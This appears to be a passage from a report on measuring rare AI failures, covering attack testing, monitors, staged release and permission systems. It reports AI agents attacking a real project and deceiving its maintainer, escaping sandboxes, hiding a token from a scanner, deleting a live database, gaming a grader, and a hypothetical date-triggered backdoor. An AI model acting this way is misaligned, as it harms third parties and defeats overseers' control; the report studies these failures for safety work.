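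Nobody can confirm the factor of 300 million by direct sampling. The paraphrase's higher probability is easy to check, since 10,000 answers would contain about 15 failures. When Angell and colleagues sampled directly from the paraphrases with the highest estimates, the results agreed with importance sampling. But Phi-4 would have to answer the original question about 200 billion times to produce one failure on average. If 10,000 direct answers to the original question included no harmful ones, the failure probability could still be as high as one in 3,300 by the rule of three, and the paraphrase might be only five times as likely to produce a harmful answer.

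Qwen's result is firmer, even though its estimate for the original question was zero. If its 10,000 direct answers to that question were all harmless, the paraphrase was at least 450 times as likely to produce a harmful answer.

### People who adapt to the model

Unlike most users, attackers choose their words to make a model fail, and they reuse whatever works. Suppose an attacker has 25 wordings of a forbidden question. One works 19% of the time and the others almost never work. If the attacker picks a wording at random each time, about one attempt in 130 succeeds. Once the attacker notices which wording works and uses only that one, about one in five succeeds. If the attacker then posts that wording online, it can become common within days, even if it never appeared in earlier traffic.

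Estimates for a fixed query remain valid, because neither the query nor the model has changed. Testers can still use direct sampling, importance sampling or ALE to measure how often a particular wording works. Replaying old conversations on a new model is less useful, because the attackers were adapting to the old one. The new model may resist their prompts but be vulnerable to others that nobody had a reason to try.

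Testers can also specify the attacker in advance. Angell and colleagues suggest using the output of a particular jailbreaking algorithm as the population of queries. A tail forecast like that of Jones and colleagues could then estimate how dangerous the worst of, say, 100,000 such queries would be. The forecast would apply only to that algorithm and that number of queries, and a better algorithm could find something much worse.

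Testing for attacks that develop over several messages requires a simulated user who reacts to the model's replies. Angell and colleagues give a formula for importance sampling in this case, though they did not test it. The weight of a conversation is the product of the weights of the model's replies. The probabilities of the user's messages cancel because the same simulated user writes them whichever model is replying. The weights would still become more uneven with every reply, as they do in long answers.

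### Conditions that no test contained

Hilton describes a model that behaves exactly as its developer wants until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. A billion tests run in 2026 would count as only one test of how the date affects the model. In 2032, the failure rate could go from zero to 100% for all users at once.

Direct sampling, replayed conversations and tail forecasts can't detect this failure, because none of their inputs contains the trigger. Extending a trend from a less safe version of the model doesn't help either, unless that version misbehaves without the trigger. Importance sampling over inputs could work only if testers can produce an input that convinces the model it is 2032. Hilton doubts that changing the dates on newspaper articles would be enough, since an intelligent model might notice other details that don't fit, such as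 an unlikely president.

Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers don't know how to fake, so that a few documents may happen to be convincing. Suppose the model misbehaves only when a document contains three clues, and each clue appears independently in one in 1,000 random documents. In a million documents, each clue would appear about 1,000 times, but there would be only a 0.1% chance that at least one document contained all three. By examining the inside of the model, testers might find the parts that respond to each clue and work out that the model misbehaves when all three parts are active. They could then estimate a probability of one in a billion without seeing the failure. Activation extrapolation is a simple step in this direction.

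Even a perfect estimate of this kind would not predict how often the model would fail in the real 2032, when nearly every document with a date would contain all the clues and the probability would be close to 1 instead of one in a billion. The developer could still learn from the estimate that the model has the failure, and then train it away or choose another model.

Testers can easily set up some conditions, such as a language, an operating system or the date on a computer's clock. If a model always fails under one of them, a single trial under that condition exposes the failure, so ten trials in each of 100 conditions are more likely to expose such a failure than 1,000 trials in one.

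### New tools

New tools change what a model can do, even if people's requests stay the same. An agent without email access can't email a confidential file to the wrong person. Its failure rate for that mistake is zero, but this is no evidence of how often it will make the mistake once it has an email account.

If a model gets a new tool after release, the estimation methods still work, but testers have to apply them again with the tool available. The tool's description and results become part of the text that the model responds to, so they can change the probability of everything it does next. Testers can repeat the estimates safely with a tool simulator, provided it also simulates situations in which the model might misuse the tool.

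Tests run before an agent gets a new tool can provide some evidence about how it will use that tool, if the testers recorded failed attempts at harm. If they counted only completed harm, an agent that tried to leak a file by email and couldn't would look the same as one that never tried. The first agent will probably cause harm more often once it has an email account.

### A cyber test that reached real people

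In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model tried to attack a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The attempt did no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

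That is a failure rate of 21%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 10% to 36%. But it applies only to very unusual conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls them "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. Cyber Daily reports that the testers had also set up the tasks wrongly, so they had no apparent solution, and had not thought it necessary to tell the models not to manipulate people.

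UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated the attack by replaying the run that contained it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's experiments. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers created such a summary of the run up to just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, using a simulator to generate the results of its commands.

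Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the developer or the user, not from a summary.

The researchers also put direct questions to Mythos 5 at the same point in the task. With about four additions, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models. A low rate of bad answers to questions about an agent's conduct, such as the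 multiple-choice questions Jones and colleagues used, may therefore be a poor guide to how often the agent will misbehave during a long task.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 new simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the behaviour was more general. Each began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table compares Mythos 5's failure rates under different conditions.

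| Conditions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 21% |
| Anthropic's replays from one point in the worst run | Beginning the attack | 83% |
| UK AISI's replays with 16 additions | Continuing the attack | 100% |
| The same replays with an instruction not to attack | Continuing the attack | 12% |
| 100 new simulated challenges | Reaching the final stage of an attack | 60% |

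The researchers chose the moment where the replays start because an attack followed it. The replays therefore measure the probability of an attack once the model has reached that moment. The failure rate for a whole run also depends on how often runs reach such a moment. If one run in 43 does, and 83% of those lead to an attack, the rate for whole runs is about 2%.

The choice of population can change the rate even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. Anthropic found three of these incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It then searched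 about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents, a rate of one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, and a model without access can't break into a real system. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have had a common cause.

The 100 challenges also show why failed attempts matter when an agent gets new tools. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a failure rate of 0%. The grounds for stopping in Opus 5.5's reasoning were mostly harm or the limits of the task, while those in GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. A tool that removed those obstacles would probably raise GPT-5.5's failure rate more than Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5's result is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was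 a test of their alignment.

### Finding a failure and measuring its frequency

Testers can create difficult conditions on purpose, as UK AISI did with its 100 challenges, and such a stress test can expose failures that a far larger sample of ordinary tasks would miss. OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misaligned actions in only 0.06% of Astra's simulated coding tasks, while Astra reached the final stage of an attack 32% of the time in the hacking challenges. The two tests counted different failures, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the first result alone gave little reason to expect the second. UK AISI also ran simulated hacking challenges before Astra's release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

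A stress test measures r, the failure rate in one kind of situation, but not s, the share of real tasks in which that situation arises. If one real task in 1,000 resembles the hacking challenges, a 32% failure rate would produce one failure in about 3,100 tasks. If only one in 10 million does, the same rate would produce one failure in about 31 million tasks. The challenges provide no evidence about which share is closer to the truth.

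Even r may not carry over to real situations. Testers design their scenarios to provoke failures, so real situations of the same general kind may be less dangerous. Models may also behave differently because they notice the simulation. In its reasoning, Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of the challenges. Anthropic, which ran stress tests on models from six developers in the summer of 2026, describes the results as what it finds when it actively looks for misalignment, which is a more modest claim than a failure rate.

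Tests that start in the middle of a bad act have the same limitation. In one experiment, UK AISI placed models partway through an act of sabotage and counted how often they continued it. Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 continued 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. To turn the 7% into a failure rate for whole tasks, testers would need to know how often Mythos Preview starts such sabotage on its own.

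The missing share is sometimes easier to measure than the failure rate. In the example at the start of this section, the unusual requests are ten times as common as the failures they cause. Testers can count these requests in old traffic without waiting for a model to fail, then multiply the count by the 10% failure rate from a stress test. If the requests become more common, testers only have to count them again. This doesn't work for a trigger such as a future date, which old traffic can't contain.

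A stress test without failures can give an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use if its conditions are at least as dangerous as anything the model will meet. Opus 5.5 completed all 100 challenges without reaching the final stage of an attack. If each challenge counts as one trial, the upper bound is 3%, and it would also apply to easier tasks. But testers would have to show that those tasks are easier, and the paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested suggest that nobody can judge this just by reading the tasks.

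## Detecting rare failures after release

Once a model is in use, its developer no longer has to guess what people will ask it. The difficulty is finding the few failures among millions of real conversations. The number a monitor can expect to find each day is

expected detections = interactions × share examined × failure rate × sensitivity.

Take a service with 10 million conversations a day and a failure rate of one in a million. If the monitor examines 5% of the conversations and flags 60% of the failures in them, it will find

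10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.000001 × 0.6 = 0.3

failures a day. The model fails ten times a day and each failure has a 3% chance of detection, so about 33 failures will occur, on average, by the time the developer finds one. That takes a little over three days. There is also a 5% chance of finding nothing in ten days, by which time the model will have failed about 100 times.

### From a flag to a confirmed failure

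Nearly all of the monitor's flags will be wrong. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 500 false alarms a day from the 500,000 conversations it examines, or about 1,700 for every real failure. At three minutes each, a person would need 25 hours to review one day's false alarms. A review pipeline can reduce this work in stages.

1. The monitor flags suspicious conversations.
2. A slower and more capable model examines the flagged conversations and discards most of the false alarms.
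3. A person reads what remains and decides whether each case is a real failure.
4. Engineers run the confirmed cases again many times to tell odd inputs from unlucky outputs.
5. They search stored conversations for other failures of the same kind.

Suppose the second model keeps 90% of the real failures and discards 99% of the false alarms. People then read five false alarms a day instead of 500, while the real failures that reach them fall only from 0.3 to 0.27 a day. This assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true.

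Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts in two automated stages for break-ins like those that happened during its cyber tests. The first stage selected the 1.9% of transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and Claude examined those in the second. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging. However, a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, and Anthropic knew what these four looked like before it began.

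Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar process for checking the company's training environments, in which automated monitors flagged suspicious environments and people decided what to do about them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. By spring 2026, problems were also appearing faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers of live conversations would be under at least as much pressure to dismiss flags, because someone who has rejected 1,700 false alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next flag to be false too.

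### Which conversations to examine

The developer can find more failures without giving reviewers more to read. It could run the monitor on all conversations, rather than 5% of them, and flag only the most suspicious. If this stricter setting had a false-positive rate of 0.005%, it would still produce 500 false alarms a day. Even if its sensitivity fell to 20%, it would find two failures a day instead of 0.3. However, the monitor would need 20 times as much computing, and the gain would disappear if real failures looked no more suspicious than false alarms.

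Wider coverage also affects privacy. For each of the 500 daily false alarms, a person reads a conversation in which the model did nothing wrong. That is more than 180,000 conversations a year, many of them about health, money or relationships. A second automated stage that discards 99% of false alarms would cut the number people read to about 1,800, although software would still process the rest. A developer may also have promised some customers not to keep their conversations, so those can't be searched later.

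Average coverage can hide large gaps. A developer that examines half the conversations in one small product and none in its other products might have an average coverage of 5%, but it will never find a failure that occurs only in those other products. The developer therefore has to apply the formula to each type of traffic separately. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, reports coverage ranging from 100% for some types of traffic to 0.02% for others, with people reviewing about 50 transcripts a week. In the example, a developer examining 0.02% of conversations would take more than two years, on average, to find a failure, and the model would have failed about 8,300 times by then.

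Monitoring may also cover fewer conversations than the developer believes. Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers failed to run on one group of conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026, before Anthropic noticed.

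A classifier with a false-positive rate of just 0.001% would have wrongly flagged more than 1,000 of those 133 million chats, so a total of zero flags would have shown that something was wrong with the classifier. Developers can check for such faults by counting flags separately for each type of traffic, and by inserting known failures at random to see whether the alarms arrive.

### Blocking, reversing and finding out later

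The formula counts detections regardless of when they happen, but a monitor can block a harmful action only if it examines the action before it takes effect. After the cyber incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that does this in its test environments. If a model tries to escape from the environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

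False alarms matter more when a monitor blocks actions, because each one interrupts somebody's work. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless actions, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 10% of harmless tasks that take 100 actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system that pauses an agent's session and lets the user decide whether to continue. The company deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

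A slower monitor can still prevent lasting harm if someone can undo the action. Deleted files may be recoverable for a month, but a thief may be able to use a leaked password within minutes. If a monitor checks the logs once a day and the damage becomes permanent after an hour, even a monitor that detects every failure will catch only about 4% of them in time.

OpenAI had a case of this with an internal model designed to work for very long periods. The model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and had been told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that isolated it from the internet, then published its method on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking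 entries cited it.

The break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests left more time to intervene. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a monitor checking every hour could have stopped one partway through. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk tests in real time, and for most tests it ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It found three of the incidents in July 2026, after a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search. It found the fourth, which had happened in January, in August because the first search had left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access.

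Detecting a failure that late can only prevent future ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the commentary discusses, therefore makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models.

### Gradual release as a statistical test

Releasing a model to a few users first can limit the damage from failures the developer has not yet found. It also tests the model, because each interaction the monitor examines without finding a failure lowers the upper bound on the failure rate. If the monitor examines all 100,000 interactions each day and catches 60% of failures, a day without a detected failure is equivalent to 60,000 clean trials with a perfect grader. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes 3 million such trials, or 50 days.

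If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the model would fail about five times during those 50 days, and the monitor would have a 5% chance of missing every failure. If the monitor examined only 5% of interactions, the same test would take 1,000 days.

Adding users in steps is much faster. In this example, each step lasts five days and has ten times the traffic of the one before, and the monitor finds no failures. The last column gives the expected number of failures on the first day of the next step if the failure rate equals the upper bound.

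| Interactions a day | Total clean trials, allowing for sensitivity | Upper bound | Failures on the first day of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 9 |
| 1 million | 3.33 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 9 |

After 15 days, the service is ready to move to 10 million interactions a day. If the developer had gone straight from 10,000 to 10 million, there could have been 1,000 failures on the first day. Whether even nine failures are acceptable depends on what the model can do, and they would not be acceptable if they were catastrophic.

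The bound assumes that early users resemble later ones. A company's own staff are convenient early users because the company can watch them closely, but they may write clearer instructions than the public and are unlikely to attack the model. Choosing early users at random avoids this problem, but misses people who will start using the service because of the new model.

Restarting the count after every repair is as misleading here as in tests before release. Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million and none of the developer's repairs has any effect. A developer who keeps restarting will still get 50 days in a row without a detection, after about 318 days on average.

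If the developer tried to save time by comparing the number of unreviewed flags from the old and new models, it would miss the rarest failures. With a 0.1% false-positive rate, each model would get about 5,000 false alarms in 5 million interactions, and the difference between the two counts would typically vary by about 100 through chance. The new model would need around 200 extra flags to stand out. At 60% sensitivity, that corresponds to a rise in the failure rate of about one in 15,000, so somebody has to confirm individual cases to detect a smaller rise.

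OpenAI's long-running model shows that a small release can be useful even without a numerical bound on the failure rate. During limited use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, so the company paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not say how many tasks the model had done. If the model had done 10,000 tasks and the monitor detected 60% of serious circumventions, the upper bound on their rate would be one in 2,000 tasks.

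### Updating a forecast as traffic arrives

Developers who made a forecast before release can combine it with what the monitor finds. One way is to treat the forecast as though it came from an earlier test with a failures in b trials, so that the forecast rate is a/b. If the monitor then examines n interactions with sensitivity s and finds k failures, the updated estimate is

(a + k)/(b + ns).

For a forecast of one in a million, the developer might set a at 1 and b at a million. Ten days at 100,000 interactions a day with no detections would lower the estimate to one in 1.6 million. A single detection in those ten days would instead raise it to one in 800,000.

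The choice of a determines how quickly data from real traffic outweighs the forecast. Even an a of 1 can give the forecast too much weight. It implies less than one chance in a billion that the true rate is at least 21 times the forecast, yet OpenAI's error for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was roughly that large. Reducing a and b in proportion would allow for such errors.

Traffic can still quickly correct the forecast for a common failure. In the first 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, OpenAI's grader would have flagged about 35 cases of calculator hacking instead of the expected two. With a set to 1, the formula would have raised the estimate to about 23 per 100,000. Both rates are measured in flags, so no correction for sensitivity is needed.

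Even if a failure is too rare to appear in early traffic, the developer can update a tail forecast like Jones and colleagues'. If the developer can estimate an elicitation probability for each query, refitting the line to a million live queries instead of 1,000 test queries would cut the extrapolation to a day of ChatGPT traffic from a factor of 2.5 million to 2,500. Traffic should count for less as it ages in any of these updates, because Williams and colleagues found that failure rates varied from week to week even when the model stayed the same.

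### How sensitive the monitors are

All of these calculations depend on sensitivity, which is the hardest term to measure. Developers can estimate it by replaying past failures and counting how many the monitor catches. After its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI built a monitor that examines the whole course of a task, then replayed a small set of the situations in which the failures had occurred. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives no numbers.

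In one of the misses, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it ran. OpenAI judged the case minor, which may be right about the outcome, but the same command could have done more damage on a machine that responded faster.

Examining the whole task matters because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. In an earlier case, a scanner blocked the long-running model from using an authentication token, a code that gives access to a system. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner never found the complete token. A monitor that examines actions one at a time could have high sensitivity on ordinary tests and still miss every failure of this kind.

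Anthropic tested several monitors on the three cyber incidents it had investigated in depth. Its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers that protect its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three attacks. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. With only three cases, that result is compatible with these classifiers blocking anywhere from about 9% to 99% of such attacks.

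A new set of monitors that examine the model's written reasoning after the event missed the most serious case. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and fifteen systems installed it. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, so the monitors concluded that nobody was being harmed. OpenAI's model had stated in its reasoning that it was getting round the scanner. Because reasoning can either reveal a failure or disguise it, there is a good reason to run one monitor that examines both the reasoning and the actions, and another that examines only the actions.

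Replays like these probably overstate sensitivity to new failures, since the developers already knew what they were looking for. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports on the document that Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator in October 2026, before its planned public share sale. In it, the company acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss misbehaviour that is subtle or spread thinly over many actions.

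METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or training were good. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and they called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

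Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had withheld from the public version of its report. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. Their conclusion gives little reassurance about later models, because a more capable model could do more harm if the monitoring stayed as weak.

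### Failures that leave no signal

If a monitor can't recognise a failure, its sensitivity to that failure is zero, and a clean record of any length is no evidence that the failure is absent. User reports can reveal some of the failures it misses. But if one user in five notices a failure, and one in 20 of those reports it, ten failures a day will produce on average one report every ten days. Calculator hacking would have produced even fewer, since a user who receives the right answer has little reason to complain. Biased advice or a small error in a long piece of code would also produce few reports, because it may cause harm months later without anyone connecting it to the model.

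People outside an AI company sometimes notice failures that its users and monitors miss, or that the company has not made public. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The posts were easy to spot because the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years, but on a busy site they might have passed for ordinary spam.

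Disclosure helps other developers as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several of its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during cyber tests in July 2026. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

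Developers can roughly estimate how many failures they are missing if they have two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. If one method finds A failures, another finds B, and C of these are the same, the estimated total is

A × B/C.

For example, if a monitor finds 30 failures and users report 20, with six in both groups, the estimated total is 100 failures, of which 56 remain undiscovered. The calculation assumes that users are no more likely to report the failures the monitor catches than the ones it misses. In practice, both tend to find the obvious failures, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also excludes failures that neither could detect.

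### The comparison with medicines

Drug regulators accept that tests before approval will miss rare harms. The trials of a new drug typically include a few thousand people, so by the rule of three they can easily miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. After approval, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and drug companies. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme to collect such reports in 1964, after thalidomide, a drug taken for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

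*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Regulators also often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they compare proportions of reports instead of rates of harm. If liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of the reports about all others, the ratio of four is a reason to investigate. An AI developer could compare models in the same way, using the proportion of complaints that involve deleted files, without knowing what share of users complain. In both fields, publicity can distort the ratio by encouraging people to report one kind of harm.

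Reports work best for harms unusual enough for someone to suspect the drug, and are much worse at revealing an increase in something common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a randomised trial showed it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. A doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller. Similarly, if a new model made slightly more programming mistakes than the old one, few users would notice, but the developer could detect the difference by assigning users to the two models at random and comparing the results.

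When AI developers discover a new kind of failure, they can search old conversations for it, as Anthropic did with its 481 million transcripts. This gives them a big advantage over drug regulators, who usually can't go back and examine patients for a symptom that nobody recorded. But a drug's composition stays the same from year to year, while a developer may change a model's instructions or tools every few weeks, making the evidence collected before each change less relevant.

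## Choosing which actions an agent may take

A developer rarely knows an agent's true failure rate, but still has to decide whether the agent may delete files or move money. An upper bound is enough for that decision if the developer can also estimate how often the agent will use the affordance and how much damage a failure would do. For each affordance,

residual harm = uses × upper bound on the failure rate × harm per failure × share of harm that detection cannot prevent or undo.

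Suppose a coding agent has passed 3,000 tests of editing files under version control, which keeps every earlier version of a file, and 3,000 tests of deleting live databases. By the rule of three, either failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The other figures in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Editing files | Deleting databases |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
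| Upper bound on the failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm per failure | $100 | $100,000 |
| Share of harm that remains | 1% | 100% |
| Residual harm a day | Up to $1,000 | Up to $1 million |

In this example, deletion makes up only 1% of uses, and the agent could make 1,000 bad edits a day but only ten bad deletions. The developer should still restrict deletion first, because its residual harm could be 1,000 times as high as that of editing.

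### When the ranking changes

The ranking reverses only if the figures are wrong by a combined factor of more than 1,000.

| Change to the example | Editing files | Deleting databases |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo a bad edit | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Nobody can undo a bad edit, and each costs $10,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| Backups undo 99% of the harm from deletions | $1,000 | $10,000 |
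| The agent deletes only five databases a day | $1,000 | $500 |

The second row is plausible because some files control live systems. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents routinely edit files to achieve the same effects as dangerous commands. If such an edit causes a server to lose data, restoring the file from version control won't bring the data back.

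Suppose 1% of the million daily edits are of this kind, and a bad one costs as much as a deleted database. The 3,000 tests would have included only about 30 such edits, so the upper bound on the failure rate for these edits is about one in ten. They could then do $100 million of residual harm a day, far more than the deletions. Testers therefore need to group the actions within an affordance by how much harm they can do before testing it.

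### Harm that someone notices in time

An action is reversible in practice only if someone notices the failure before it becomes permanent. If people notice a share q of failures in time and can then undo a share v of the harm, the share of harm that remains is 1 − qv. Version control makes v close to 1 for most edits, but if nobody notices a subtle bug for a year, q is close to 0 and the old version of the file is of little use.

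In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jeremy Crane, said that a single request also deleted the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, explains that the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, the deletion was immediate. Railway recovered the data. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the 48-hour period now applies to both methods.

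That deletion took nine seconds, so no one could have stopped it once it began. Under the new rule, a person has two days to notice that a database is missing, and this is usually obvious within minutes. Railway's change made the action much safer, though the agent is no less likely to attempt it.

Detection can also limit the total harm if the developer stops the agent at the first detected failure. If the monitor catches 60% of failures, the agent makes fewer than two bad edits on average by the time it is stopped, causing about $167 of damage before anyone undoes them. Each hour of delay in detection could allow up to 42 more bad edits.

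This makes it reasonable to permit reversible actions whose failures are visible, even when the upper bound on the failure rate is high. It doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic. After 3,000 clean tests, there could still be almost a 10% chance of at least one failure in 100 uses, and even a perfect monitor would report the failure only after it happened.

### What permission systems catch

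Most of what agents do today is easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

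In the sample, 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions, and these could account for most of the possible harm, as in the database example. The average action is also a poor guide to the most dangerous agents. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to control such actions. The software blocks some outright, allows others automatically and asks a person about the rest, according to how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. The system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces most of the questions with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out three tiers:

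1. The agent may read and search files freely, because this changes nothing.
2. It may edit files inside the project, because people can review and reverse the edits through version control.
3. A classifier examines everything else, including shell commands and web requests, and blocks actions that are destructive or that the user hasn't authorised.

The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 8% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) hasn't agreed to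 let it overwrite the project's history.

Ji and colleagues tested the same system on deliberately ambiguous tasks, and it missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One reason was that the classifier never examines edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. A developer who used the 17% figure for tasks like these would underestimate the residual harm almost fivefold.

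OpenAI's Auto-review has a similar role in Codex, but it reviews the agent's requests to act outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent takes 9,280 of them within the sandbox and asks to go outside it for the other 720. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials the agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

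The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled it into approving commands, and that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox. OpenAI calls the system "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits on files and internet access stay the same. If the reviewer misjudges one request, the sandbox's other limits still apply.

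### Approving without reading

People tend to approve requests without reading them, which weakens human approval even though it looks like the safest of these controls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

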